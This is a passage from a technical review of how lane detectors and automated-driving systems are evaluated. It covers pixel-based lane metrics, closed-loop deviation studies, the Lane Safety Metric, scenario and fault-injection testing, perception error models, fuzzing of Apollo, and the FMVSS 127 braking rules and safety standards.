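A fixed tolerance in pixels allows a larger sideways error at greater distances. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, mounted 1.3 metres above a flat road, 20 pixels correspond to 20 cm at a distance of 10 metres and to 1.2 metres at 60 metres. If the rows are 10 pixels apart and run from 10 to 500 pixels below the horizon, only six of the 50 show road more than 20 metres away. The table applies the TuSimple rules to two errors on a straight road.

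| Detected line | Rows within 20 pixels | TuSimple result | Effect on lane centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm too far left throughout | 17 of 50 (34%) | Miss and false alarm | The lane centre moves 7.5 cm if the other line is correct |
| Bends away with a radius of 500 metres | 44 of 50 (88%) | Correct | If both lines bend, the car steers into a curve that isn't there |

At 30 m/s, such a false bend takes the car to the edge of its lane in about one second, just like a real bend that the car fails to follow. Both lines would count as correct, so the detector would get a perfect F1 score.

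### Four detectors steer a simulated car

Sato and Chen describe their work as the first large-scale study of how well lane detectors support automated driving. They tested one detector from each of the four families on 100 one-second clips of human driving at more than 48 km/h. They marked both lines of the car's own lane in all 2,000 frames, so lines from neighbouring lanes could not distort the scores.

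The simulated car had the wheelbase of a Toyota RAV4, drove at the recorded speed and used openpilot's steering controller. When the car left the recorded path, the software warped the next image to show the road from the new position. An error in one frame could therefore affect all later ones.

Their main measure, end-to-end lateral deviation, is the car's largest distance from the lane centre during the clip. If $L_t$ is the car's sideways position at time $t$ and $C_t$ that of the lane centre, it is

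$$\max_{t \le T_E} |L_t - C_t|$$

with $T_E$ set to one second. Computing it takes too long for use during training, so Sato and Chen added a per-frame version. The car steers by the detector's output for a single frame and then follows the true lane centre, which requires no further images. With $\tilde L_t$ for the resulting position and $T_p$ for the number of simulated frames, the measure is

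$$\frac{1}{T_p}\max_{1 \le t \le T_p} |\tilde L_t - C_t|$$

They also ran the clips with misleading road surfaces. These are the averages, with end-to-end deviation in metres:

| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary road | F1, ordinary road | Deviation, ordinary road | Accuracy, misleading surface | F1, misleading surface | Deviation, misleading surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN (segmentation) | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
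| UltraFast (row-wise) | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| PolyLaneNet (curve-fitting) | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| LaneATT (anchor-based) | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

On ordinary roads, PolyLaneNet's accuracy was 15 points below SCNN's, but the car stayed just as close to the lane centre with either detector. Anyone choosing by F1 would have rejected PolyLaneNet, even though the car steered no worse with it than with the other detectors.

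The clips may be too short to reveal a difference between the detectors, because a small steering error takes more than a second to build up. All four detectors also took over the same car in the same position, and Sato and Chen note that on ordinary roads the direction of the deviation depends heavily on that starting state.

On the misleading surfaces, the models' deviations differed more and the ranking changed. PolyLaneNet had the lowest F1 score but the smallest deviation. LaneATT had both the lowest accuracy and the largest deviation, but PolyLaneNet ranked only third in accuracy.

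PolyLaneNet lost its lead after further training. Sato and Chen trained all four detectors on another 100 clips, after which each had an accuracy of 0.92 or 0.93 on ordinary roads. Their deviations still ranged from 0.13 metres for PolyLaneNet to 0.20 for SCNN. On misleading surfaces, SCNN now deviated by 0.52 metres and PolyLaneNet by 0.54, although Sato and Chen still describe PolyLaneNet as the most robust in the text of their appendix.

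### A negative correlation is good news

Sato and Chen use a different calculation to draw a stronger conclusion, that recent gains in accuracy and F1 scores may not have improved automated driving and may even have made it worse. For each detector, they correlated its scores with the deviations across the 100 ordinary clips. The correlations ranged from −0.57 to −0.65 for accuracy and from −0.55 to −0.60 for F1.

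The results support the opposite conclusion. A negative correlation between detector accuracy and deviation means that the car stayed closer to the lane centre on clips where the detector was more accurate, as we would expect if the score is useful.

The inference would make sense if Sato and Chen had reversed the sign of the deviation, but their supplement doesn't mention doing so. It also reports positive correlations between deviation and the detector's error in metres, as expected if both are ordinary distances. In the main text, they call 0.18 metres the "highest" deviation in a column that also contains 0.21, apparently meaning the best. They may also have confused higher with better when they interpreted the correlations.

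When the sign of the correlation is read correctly, the old scores look much better on ordinary roads. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with end-to-end deviation, averaged over the four detectors. Values are positive where a better score goes with less deviation.

| Measure | Ordinary road | Misleading surface |
|---|---|---|
| TuSimple accuracy | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Per-frame deviation | 0.59 | 0.95 |
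| Mean error in metres | 0.41 | 0.29 |

On ordinary roads, accuracy predicted deviation as well as the new per-frame measure, and better for three of the four detectors. The error in metres predicted it less well. Sato and Chen explain that distant points dominate this error because detection errors are largest there, although those points affect the steering least.

They also looked for better thresholds, and their table lists 5 pixels and 0.9 as the best for ordinary roads. But these values weaken the correlations. The average for accuracy goes from −0.60 to −0.38, so the original 20 pixels were the better choice.

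The per-frame measure is clearly better on misleading surfaces, though 0.95 probably makes it look better than it is. To compute it for a given frame, Sato and Chen first let the detector steer the car up to the previous frame, so both measures already include any drift by then.

The correlations also compare easy and hard clips for one detector, whereas a buyer compares detectors. Accuracy can be a good measure for comparing clips but a poor one for comparing detectors. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Waymo's work on automated driving. Within one family of network designs, error on recorded drives predicted failures in closed-loop simulation, but the relationship did not hold across designs.

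### The Lane Safety Metric

Lateral deviation in metres does not account for what lies beside the lane. In *LSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024) proposed a Lane Safety Metric for automated vehicles that also accounts for these surroundings and the detector's range. The metric has three parts and scores each frame from 0 to 1.

The first is detection range, which requires the shorter of the two detected lines to cover the car's full stopping distance plus a 10 percent margin. If it does not, the metric computes how fast the car would still be going after braking over the detected distance, in case the lane ends where the detected line ends. It gives 0 if that speed exceeds 16.7 m/s (60 km/h).

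The second part is lateral accuracy. For a lane of width $w_l$ and a vehicle of width $w_v$, the centre of the detected lane may be off by

$$th_{\text{lat}} = \frac{w_l - w_v}{2}$$

before a vehicle following it leaves the lane. The score falls evenly from 1 to 0.8 as the error grows to 80 percent of this limit. Beyond that, the third part takes over and rates the likely collision by the speeds involved and by what is next to the lane, such as oncoming traffic or a pavement with pedestrians. The final score is the lower of the range score and the lateral or scene score.

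Three constructed cases show how far the metric can depart from precision and recall:

| Detected lane | Speed | Precision | Recall | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left line ends after 30 metres, right line after 60 | 100 km/h | 100% | 75% | 0 |
| Right line strays towards a pavement for 10 metres | 50 km/h | 83% | 100% | 0 |
| Both lines misplaced, but the centre is nearly right | 50 km/h | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |

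The second and third cases are good reasons to score the lane centre instead of the separate lines. The first is less relevant to lane centring, which does not normally brake for the end of a lane. A line detected for 30 metres gives the steering a path for only 1.1 seconds at 100 km/h, but the next frame normally extends it.

Gamerdinger and colleagues then ran UltraFast and LaneATT on ten simulated ten-second drives. LaneATT had the higher F1 score on all ten and the higher average safety score on eight. On one rural road, LaneATT had the higher F1 (0.56 against 0.22) but the lower safety score (0.13 against 0.47). The correlation between F1 and the safety score across the ten drives, calculated from their tables, is about 0.7 for each detector. They conclude that none of the usual measures is suitable for assessing safety. That is fair for a single drive, but F1 and the safety score agree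 more often than the conclusion suggests.

Neither detector steered the simulated car, so the comparison cannot establish which score better predicts a lane departure. The averages are also hard to interpret. LaneATT's average of 0.59 on one town road falls in the class "bad, low probability of minor injuries", but its scores on individual frames ranged from 0 to 0.99. Losing the lane for five seconds straight could produce the same average as losing it in every second frame, but only the continuous loss would be likely to take the car out of its lane.

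### Zero for a single line

The metric gives 0 when the detector finds no lane or only one marking. Gamerdinger and colleagues argue that safe planning is impossible with a single marking because the width of the lane is uncertain. They allow an exception for roads without a centre marking, where software could calculate the missing line from the two road edges.

Uncertainty about lane width is a weak reason for a low score if the vehicle can follow one line. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide remembers a lane width of 3.5 metres and keeps its centre 1.75 metres from the line it can see. If the lane narrows to 3 metres, the car is 25 cm off-centre and its side is still 35 cm from the unseen line. The metric's own lateral rule would score this position 0.90.

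The score also depends on whether the network or the planner adds a second line that was not detected. If the network adds it 3.5 metres from the first, the metric counts two lines and gives 0.90 for lateral accuracy. If the network outputs only the detected line and the planner adds the other, the score is 0, although the car drives the same path.

Losing one lane line is a reason for caution because a second line can expose an error in the first. With only one line, the software is less likely to notice that it is following a tar seam or the edge of an exit. How much this matters depends on the function. Ford's BlueCruise needs markings on both sides, so losing one should lead to a handover to the driver rather than a lane departure. A system that acts only near the edge of the lane can still guard the side where it detects a line. For driver assistance, it would make more sense to score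 what the system does after losing a line, including how long it continues to operate and whether it warns the driver.

### Closed-loop scores have faults too

Some newer benchmarks avoid many of these assumptions by letting the detector steer. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) reports accuracy and F1 for lane detectors and also evaluates openpilot's final driving decisions in the CARLA driving simulator.

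The other recent comparisons concern planners, which output an automated vehicle's path directly. *WorkIng* (2026) tested two planners in simulated motorway work zones and found their closed-loop results too close to tell apart. The test did reveal a trade-off between making progress and driving safely, which a replay of recorded drives cannot show because the recording fixes the car's progress.

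A closed-loop score can also measure the wrong thing. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) examined the comfort score of Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark, and found a correlation of 0.97 across eight models between comfort and time spent standing still. A corrected, distance-based score reduced the correlation to 0.06. Average lateral deviation can be similarly misleading if engineers count it only while lane centring is active, because a system that switches itself off before every difficult bend will score well.

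### When the score becomes the training target

Developers increasingly train planners to maximise a driving score. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the driving. The score they studied multiplies penalties for collisions and for leaving the road by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. It gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. In 42 matched pairs of paths, the wrong-way path covered an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, but the mean score differed by only 0.00002.

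This score also leaves out lane keeping, but an extended version includes it. The table compares planners that first learned to imitate human driving with versions that then trained on the score or a close variant. The last two columns give the change in score when the planner had to respond to the results of its own driving. In one test, a controller and a vehicle model followed the requested path. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car exactly along that path.

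| Planner | Score before and after | Lane keeping before and after | Closed-loop change with controller | Closed-loop change with playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.863, 0.905 | 0.860, 0.802 | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.869, 0.903 | 0.857, 0.832 | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879, 0.905 | 0.863, 0.851 | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.738, 0.846 | 0.813, 0.827 | +0.186 | +0.156 |

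Three of the four planners scored higher but became worse at lane keeping. NoRD improved on both, so the decline in lane keeping is not inevitable. Zhu and colleagues point out that NoRD started from a lower score and had more room to improve.

More troublingly, training on the score had opposite effects in the last two columns. It reduced Qwen-Drive's road departures from 66 to 27 with the controller but raised them from 26 to 111 with playback. One possible explanation is that the controller smooths out erratic requests before they reach the wheels, so training never penalises them. For another planner, smoothing the requested path removed at least 70 percent of its jitter and changed the average score by less than 0.01. Zhu and colleagues have not isolated the controller's smoothing as the cause.

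A lane detector outputs lines instead of a path, but a controller has to turn that output into steering too. Sato and Chen suggest training detectors directly on per-frame deviation, which they compute with openpilot's controller and a limit on how fast the steering angle may change. A detector trained under that limit could produce unsteady lines without scoring worse. A manufacturer with a faster-acting controller would have to measure the deviation again in its own car.

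## Testing by scenario, on the track and in simulation

A scenario test runs together the parts of the car that detection and lane scores measure separately. Engineers choose a situation in advance, put the system into it and judge the system by what the car does. For example, a vehicle might be stopped in the lane just beyond a stretch of worn markings.

A car could fail this test even if its emergency braking and lane centring each passed their own. The planner needs an accurate estimate of the car's lane to determine whether the stopped vehicle is in the way. If the worn markings rotate that estimate by 1°, it is off by 1.4 metres at a distance of 80 metres. A vehicle 1.8 metres wide in the middle of the real lane then overlaps the car's expected path by only 40 cm, and the software may treat it as parked at the roadside. Neither a braking test with fresh markings nor a lane-keeping test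 on an empty road would reveal this failure.

### From a description to a single test

Engineers usually write scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, like the one above. A logical scenario turns the description into parameters, each with a range. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter, and is the only kind that can be run.

| Parameter | Five values from its range |
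|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 60, 80, 100, 120, 140 km/h |
| Length of the worn stretch | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 m |
| Contrast left in the markings | 10, 20, 40, 60, 80% |
| Distance from the end of the stretch to the stopped vehicle | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 m |
| Position of the stopped vehicle | 1 m left, 0.5 m left, centre, 0.5 m right, 1 m right |
| Light | Overcast day, low sun ahead, dusk, night with street lights, night without |

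In one concrete test, the car drives at 100 km/h on an overcast day over 60 metres of markings with 20 percent of their contrast left. The vehicle stands 25 metres beyond them, half a metre to the right, so the car enters the worn stretch 85 metres before the vehicle. If the car needs 78 metres to stop, as in the earlier calculation, it has to start responding within a quarter of a second of entering the worn stretch.

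The test also needs a pass mark, which should require the car to avoid contact and stay in its lane. If avoiding contact were enough, a car could pass by swerving into the next lane. The series should include some tests in which the right response is to do nothing, for example with the vehicle on the hard shoulder, because a system that brakes for everything would pass all the others.

Deciding which parameters matter is harder for a neural network than for ordinary software. Engineers who know of a fixed limit, such as the one at 105 km/h in the Mach-E's cruise control, can test on both sides of it. A test series that stopped at 100 km/h would have missed it. A network has no list of such limits. Mirzarazi and colleagues warn that poor interpretability can therefore leave gaps in test coverage. The table above omits the stopped vehicle's colour, which amounts to guessing that colour makes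 no difference.

### How the number of tests grows

With $n$ values for each of $k$ parameters, the number of combinations is

$$N = n^k$$

Six parameters with five values each give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ tests. A seventh parameter, such as rain, would raise the number to 78,125. At ten minutes per test, the 15,625 tests would take more than 300 eight-hour days on a test track. A simulator that needs 30 seconds per test would take 130 hours on one computer, or a little over an hour on a hundred computers.

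Engineers can run far fewer tests if they assume that most failures depend on only a few parameters at once. For six parameters with five values each, 25 well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, and 125 can include every combination of three. But if the car fails only when four particular values coincide (say, high speed, faint markings, low sun and a vehicle off to one side), the set of 125 has only a 20 percent chance of including that combination.

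Even running all 15,625 tests leaves gaps between the tested values. Glare might blind the camera only within a few degrees of sun height, which the single entry "low sun ahead" could miss. One remedy is to concentrate tests where the result changes. If the car stops in time at 80 km/h but not at 100, the next test runs at 90. This finds the boundary quickly if there is only one, but a network may well fail at 70, pass at 80 and fail again at 90.

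Even a complete grid of test scenarios does not cover every situation on the road. It includes an overturned lorry only if someone added one, and it gives a rare combination of conditions as much weight as a daily one. Inferring a failure rate from the number of passed tests requires statistical analysis as well as the grid.

### What each kind of test can reveal

The same scenario can run in several settings, from a recording to a public road.

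| Kind of test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded drives | How the network handles real images, including real glare and dirt | Anything that depends on the car's own response |
| Hardware-in-the-loop: the real control unit, connected to a simulator | Delays, dropped frames and faults in the connections | Errors that only real images or real tyres would cause |
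| Closed-loop simulation | Chains of errors, dangerous situations and many variations | Whatever the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| Track tests | How the whole car behaves, with its real sensors, brakes and tyres | Most combinations, and most kinds of object and road |
| Road trials | Situations that nobody thought of | Rare events, and dangerous ones that the driver prevents |

Replay costs little, but the recorded images no longer match what the car would see once the new software drives differently from the recorded car. Suppose the software brakes at 6 m/s² where the recorded driver kept a constant speed. After two seconds the car should be 12 metres behind the recorded car's position, but the images still show the view from that position. Replay can therefore show that braking began, but not whether the car would have stopped in time.

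A closed-loop test can hide timing errors if the simulator waits for the software. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, slowed their simulator to a fifth of normal speed while recording the network's internal activity, because the software would otherwise have dropped camera frames. That was sensible for their purpose, but traffic does not slow down when a car's computer is overloaded, and the resulting delays only show up on the real hardware at full speed.

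Track tests use real physics, unlike simulation, but offer less variety. The stopped vehicle is normally a soft dummy that looks like the back of a car, on a dry and well-kept surface. Rain is hard to repeat, and nobody will put a person in front of the car. Road trials are more varied, but when the system misses a vehicle, the test driver brakes to avoid a crash, so engineers have to work out afterwards what the system would have done.

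### Injecting faults

Engineers can also introduce an error deliberately and observe the result, a method called fault injection. They might add a smear of mud to the image, delete a detection from the classifier's output or flip a bit in the computer's memory.

The simplest experiment with the stopped vehicle is to delete its detection for one frame, then two, and so on, until the car no longer stops in time. Repeating this at different distances shows how long a detection gap the car can tolerate at each. A similar experiment moves one lane line sideways in small steps until the planner no longer treats the stopped vehicle as being in the car's lane.

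Fault injection is good at testing the checks between the classifier and the brakes, because engineers control exactly what reaches those checks. They can't use it alone to estimate how likely a crash is, because they chose the length of the gap in the classifier's output. They also need to know how often the classifier produces such gaps.

### Error models fitted from data

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, took the errors from recorded drives. A perception error model, or PEM, replaces the sensors and the networks in a simulation. It receives the true list of objects $W$ from the simulator and returns a faulty one:

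$$\text{PEM}(W) \approx W + E$$

$E$ stands for the errors. The driving software receives the faulty list and responds as if it came from real sensors, so the test doesn't require simulated camera images.

To fit the model, Piazzoni and colleagues ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source automated driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, on 1,000 scenes from nuScenes. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and has labels for two moments per second. They divided the surroundings of the car into cells, each 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep, and distinguished four levels of how much of an object is visible. For each cell and level, they estimated how detection changes from one moment to the next. If $w_{kl}$ is the number of times that state $k$ was followed by state $l$ (detected or missed), the probability of that change is

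$$a_{kl} = \frac{w_{kl}}{\sum_m w_{km}}$$

Suppose the software missed a car in some cell at 200 moments, and missed it again at the next moment in 140 of these cases. The probability that a miss continues is then 0.7. If the software misses a car it has just detected 5 percent of the time, it misses about 14 percent of cars in that cell, in gaps that last 1.7 seconds on average.

The model also gives each detected object an error in distance and direction, drawn from a normal distribution for the cell. Where a cell contains little data, the estimates rely on the neighbouring cells.

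Piazzoni and colleagues fitted three such models: one for a front camera, one for lidar, and one for camera, lidar and radar together. They connected each to Apollo's driving software in a simulator and ran three urban scenarios 500 times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car came within one metre of the pedestrian or vehicle, which they consider as severe as a collision.

| Scenario | Camera | Lidar | Camera, lidar and radar |
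|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2 | 0 | 0 |
| A vehicle ahead drives at 25 km/h | 61.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 59.0 | 0 | 0 |

The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two models did, so a test that counted misses would have rated the three roughly equal. The camera model failed because it located the pedestrian too inaccurately for the driving software to predict the collision. The combined scenario was safer than the pedestrian-only scenario because the slow vehicle made the car drive more slowly. Both results would be hard to predict from detection scores.

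The 99.2 percent figure describes one open-source program with one camera, so it does not estimate how often camera-based cars in general hit pedestrians. The model also draws a new position error at every step. With errors of 5 percent, a pedestrian 40 metres away would appear to jump by about two metres from one step to the next, which makes it very hard to work out where they are going. A real camera's errors may vary less from step to step, in which case the model makes the camera look worse than it is.

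Other simplifications make the model too lenient. It produces no false alarms, so it cannot cause phantom braking. The data is labelled only twice per second, so it cannot show gaps much shorter than half a second, although fourteen missed frames at 30 frames a second are enough to cause a crash under the earlier assumptions. A detection also counts as a match if it lies within 10 metres of the real object. This is reasonable for measuring large position errors, but a car travelling at 100 km/h with just enough room to stop hits the obstacle at about 37 km/h if it starts braking 9 metres late.

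Piazzoni and colleagues accept that an error model is valid only if the car behaves with it as it would with the real sensors. They also accept that checking this requires physical tests when the model is fitted from real data. Instead, they compare the size and distribution of the errors, a method they call arguably less effective.

Their 2020 work used error models designed by hand, and others have since built on it. Sadeghi and others replaced the tables of probabilities with a neural network. They fitted it to simulated sensor data, so they could run the same scenario with the full perception software and with the model, and compare what the car did. Innes and Ramamoorthy used error models in 2022 to estimate the probability of rare failures in automatic emergency braking. They argue that a simulation does not need realistic images if the errors that reach the driving software have the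 right distribution. That is true, but the condition is hard to meet because the rare failures happen in the tail of the distribution, where there is the least data to fit.

### Searching for dangerous scenes

An error model contains only the kinds of error that its designers thought of. In fuzzing, a method from software testing, a program instead changes the test scene repeatedly and keeps the changes that bring it closer to a chosen goal.

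Pham and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 in simulation. Apollo is an SAE Level 4 system with lidar, so the study shows how perception errors lead to crashes but not how often this happens in driver assistance. They started with ten scenes, each containing one obstacle. Their program could add, remove, move, turn or swap obstacles, or change their speed. After each five-second run, it compared the obstacles Apollo had detected with those in the simulator.

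They ran four series of 300 runs. In three of them, the program kept new scenes that activated parts of the neural network that the previous scene had left inactive. In the fourth, it kept scenes that increased the number of undetected obstacles. They then let the runs with the most worrying errors continue for up to 45 seconds.

Eleven of the 1,200 runs had adverse outcomes. The paper lists eight collisions, one needless stop and four cases in which the car ended up in the wrong place. These add up to thirteen, so some runs may belong to two categories. Eleven in 1,200 is not a crash rate, because the program searched for failures and most runs ended after five seconds, before many crashes could have happened.

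In one case, the car turned left and hit a deer that Apollo never detected as it crossed. When Pham and colleagues replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, there was no collision. In another case, Apollo detected a pedestrian in 45 percent of frames during the four seconds before the crash, planned a new path while it was not detecting them, and detected them reliably only in the last half second. Runs of missed detections were also the mechanism in the stopped-car example, but here they occurred even though Apollo had lidar as well as a camera.

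In the median run with camera and lidar combined, Apollo detected cars in 80 percent of frames and pedestrians in 30 percent. Median recall was 0.6, so in half of the runs Apollo missed at least four obstacles in ten. (The paper's text reverses this proportion and gives six in ten.) These results are surprisingly poor for software that has carried passengers. Some of the misses may come from the simulator, whose pedestrians might look different from those in the networks' training data.

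Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test series activates, did not work well here as a measure of how thorough the series was. Over 300 scenes, coverage of the lidar network rose only from 81 to 83 percent, and scenes that increased it did not contain more undetected obstacles. Pham and colleagues treat neuron coverage as a way to get varied scenes and cite other researchers who doubt whether raising it finds more bugs. Counting undetected obstacles measures more directly what a tester wants to know.

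### Simulated and real images

A simulated image can look convincing to a person and still differ from a real one in the pixel patterns that a network responds to. Simulated paint may be too evenly worn, the sun may cause no flare in the lens, and a wet road may reflect headlights incorrectly. As a result, a network may miss a simulated pedestrian that it would have detected on the street, or read simulated markings that would have been invisible to a real camera.

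The research that these two studies cite does not settle how large the gap is. Piazzoni and colleagues cite experiments by Talwar and others in which networks did not transfer well between real and synthetic images. Pham and colleagues cite work in which training on simulated images sometimes gave better results than training on real ones. These findings can both be right, since simulated images may be useful for training, where the network is later tested on real images, and still be a poor substitute for real images in that test.

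According to Pham and colleagues, simulators poorly capture how rain, surface materials and lighting affect lidar. Their simulator also could not supply Apollo with any radar data, which is a serious omission for driver assistance because many cars rely on radar.

Engineers can measure the gap for a given network by building a copy of a test track in the simulator, running the same test in both and comparing the network's outputs. If the network first detects the dummy car at 90 metres on the track but at 120 metres in the simulator, the test car has an extra 1.1 seconds to respond in the simulator at 100 km/h. Engineers could then correct for the difference, though the correction may not apply to other objects or lighting.

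### What official tests require

Regulators mostly rely on track tests, which use few scenarios and fixed pass marks. The most demanding rule for emergency braking is the American standard FMVSS 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 for new cars and light trucks. The requirements below come from *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a summary by the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026). The list of false-activation tests comes from *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, by the test-equipment maker 4activeSystems.

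| Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Stopped, slower or braking vehicle ahead | No contact at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) |
| Imminent collision with a vehicle at higher speeds | The car brakes, at speeds up to 90 mph (145 km/h) |
| Pedestrian crossing, standing or walking along the road, by day and in darkness | The car detects the pedestrian and brakes, at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h) |
| Steel plate on the road, or a gap between two vehicles | No false activation |

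Requiring a car to brake at 145 km/h is much weaker than requiring it to avoid contact at 100 km/h. If a car travelling at 145 km/h starts to brake at the last point where it could have stopped in time from 100 km/h, it will still hit the obstacle at about 105 km/h.

These tests only partly cover the stopped vehicle beyond the worn markings. eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a lead vehicle as a test device in the same lane that faces the same way as the car. This excludes a vehicle that has spun round after a crash. None of the listed situations varies the lane markings either. The false-activation tests cover two known causes of phantom braking but not shadows, which Tesla drivers often mentioned. Lorry drivers have also complained that their vehicles brake for the shadows of overpasses, according to *NHTSA*, a report on the rule in the trucking magazine Land Line.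 NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints of false braking in Freightliner lorries since 2023.

Carmakers object most to the rule against any contact at 100 km/h. Their association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025 and calls the standard practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. The association also predicts that cars would brake erratically.

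At high speed, a car may have to brake while the driver might still be about to swerve. On a dry road that allows a deceleration of 9 m/s², a car travelling at 100 km/h has to start full braking 1.5 seconds before impact to stop in time, but the driver can still steer around the obstacle until about one second before impact. Below roughly 65 km/h this conflict disappears, because the car can wait until swerving is no longer possible and still stop. However, few drivers deliberately approach a stopped car at 100 km/h and swerve at the last moment. The more serious problem with braking early is that the software has less time to reject a false obstacle.

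The court case has been on hold since February 2025, and the requirements have barely changed. The November 2024 amendments, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), clarified the warning signals and corrected a mistake in the test with a hidden pedestrian. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The title of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the extension is only a proposal, open to comments for 60 days after publication. The 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA adopts the proposal.

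One reason NHTSA gives for the extension is that, in preliminary tests of 2025 car models, emergency braking had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency published no breakdown with this statement, so it is unclear how many cars failed, at what speeds, and whether the networks detected the targets too late or the cars braked too gently. The finding is consistent with the two BlueCruise crashes, which happened at night and at close to 120 km/h. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension an unnecessary delay that puts road users at risk. The test results support both sides, because they show that the standard is hard to meet and that cars on sale have the weakness it addresses.

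A car can have emergency braking without passing these tests. Under a voluntary agreement, twenty manufacturers had fitted it to at least 95 percent of their new American vehicles by the end of 2023, years before any of them had to comply with the standard. NHTSA's consumer ratings do not always provide independent results. For 2026 models, the agency gives credit for new driver-assistance features if the manufacturer attests that the car passes (NHTSA, 2025).

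The United Nations rules, which apply in Europe and many other countries, set a lower standard for braking. In its original form, UN Regulation No 152 requires a car to avoid a stationary car at up to about 40 km/h, but a car travelling at 60 km/h may still hit it at 35 km/h. UN Regulation No 79 tests lane keeping on a bend with markings on both sides, neither of which the car may cross. A system can pass this test without being tried on worn markings. For systems that assist with steering and speed together, UN Regulation No 171 adds drives on public roads to the track tests. Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme, awards star ratings, and a poor result may reduce a manufacturer's sales but does not keep the car off the market. Since 2026, crash avoidance has been one of four parts of its rating.

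### Networks that output a path

Some networks turn camera images directly into a path or a steering angle. Pham and colleagues, who call these networks driving models, wrote in 2024 that developers much prefer separate modules in practice because a single network handles complex situations badly. That may not stay true, since the planners Zhu and colleagues examined in 2026 output a path directly.

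Such a network may have no separate classifier to score. It outputs no object list or lane lines, so testers cannot count misses and false alarms or check lane detection against the marked lanes. An error model cannot add errors to an object list, because the network never passes one to another component. Fuzzing can no longer search for undetected obstacles and has to use neuron coverage or the car's behaviour instead.

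Developers can also train the network to output objects and lane lines, which testers can score. But the path may not depend on these extra outputs. A network could correctly report the stopped vehicle and still plan a path through it, or fail to report it and stop anyway. A good score for the extra outputs is therefore weaker evidence than the same score for a classifier whose output the planner has to use.

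Alternatively, engineers can test with pairs of images. In one test, they show the network the same road with and without the stopped vehicle, and the planned speed should fall only when the vehicle is there. In another, which requires no labels, they add artificial rain to a recorded image and check that the planned path stays roughly the same. Pham and colleagues mention two studies that altered the weather in images. The rain test can reveal instability, but a network that plans the same wrong path in sunshine and in rain would pass it.

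Track tests work the same way for a single network as for separate modules, because engineers can put a dummy car in the lane without knowing how the software works. But if the test car hits the dummy, the cause is harder to find with a single network. With separate modules, engineers can check whether the classifier reported the vehicle and when the planner requested braking. If they have only the images and the path from a single network, they may have to repeat the test with a different dummy, different markings or different light until the path changes.

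## Estimating the remaining risk and arguing that it is acceptable

A car that has passed every track test can still fail in road conditions that the tests didn't cover. Before selling the car, the manufacturer has to estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safety measures, and argue that it is acceptable. Engineers call this argument and its evidence a safety case.

### Four standards

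Four standards cover different parts of this work. The examples in the last column all concern an overturned trailer in the lane.

| Standard | Current edition | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Faults in electronics and software | A memory fault deletes the trailer from the tracker's list |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Dangerous behaviour without any fault | The network works as built but doesn't recognise the trailer |
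| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | AI components and their data | The training images contain no overturned trailers |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision | The manufacturer has to justify its claim that the vehicle copes with such objects |

Researchers give different dates for ISO/PAS 8800. Pavlitska and colleagues date it to 2022, but in 2024 Abrecht and colleagues still described it as upcoming. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) cites the published document as ISO/PAS 8800:2024. Pavlitska and colleagues also date UL 4600 to 2022, which fits its second edition.

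ISO/PAS 8800 supplements the two older ISO standards. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers should apply it whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model whose behaviour contributes to the risk. It links every safety requirement for the model to requirements for the data. For example, if the model must detect overturned trailers, the data must include images of them. UL 4600 is written for vehicles without a supervising driver. A manufacturer of driver-assistance systems can use its method of argument, but the standard does not specify how far the argument may rely on the driver.

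### Rating a missed stationary vehicle

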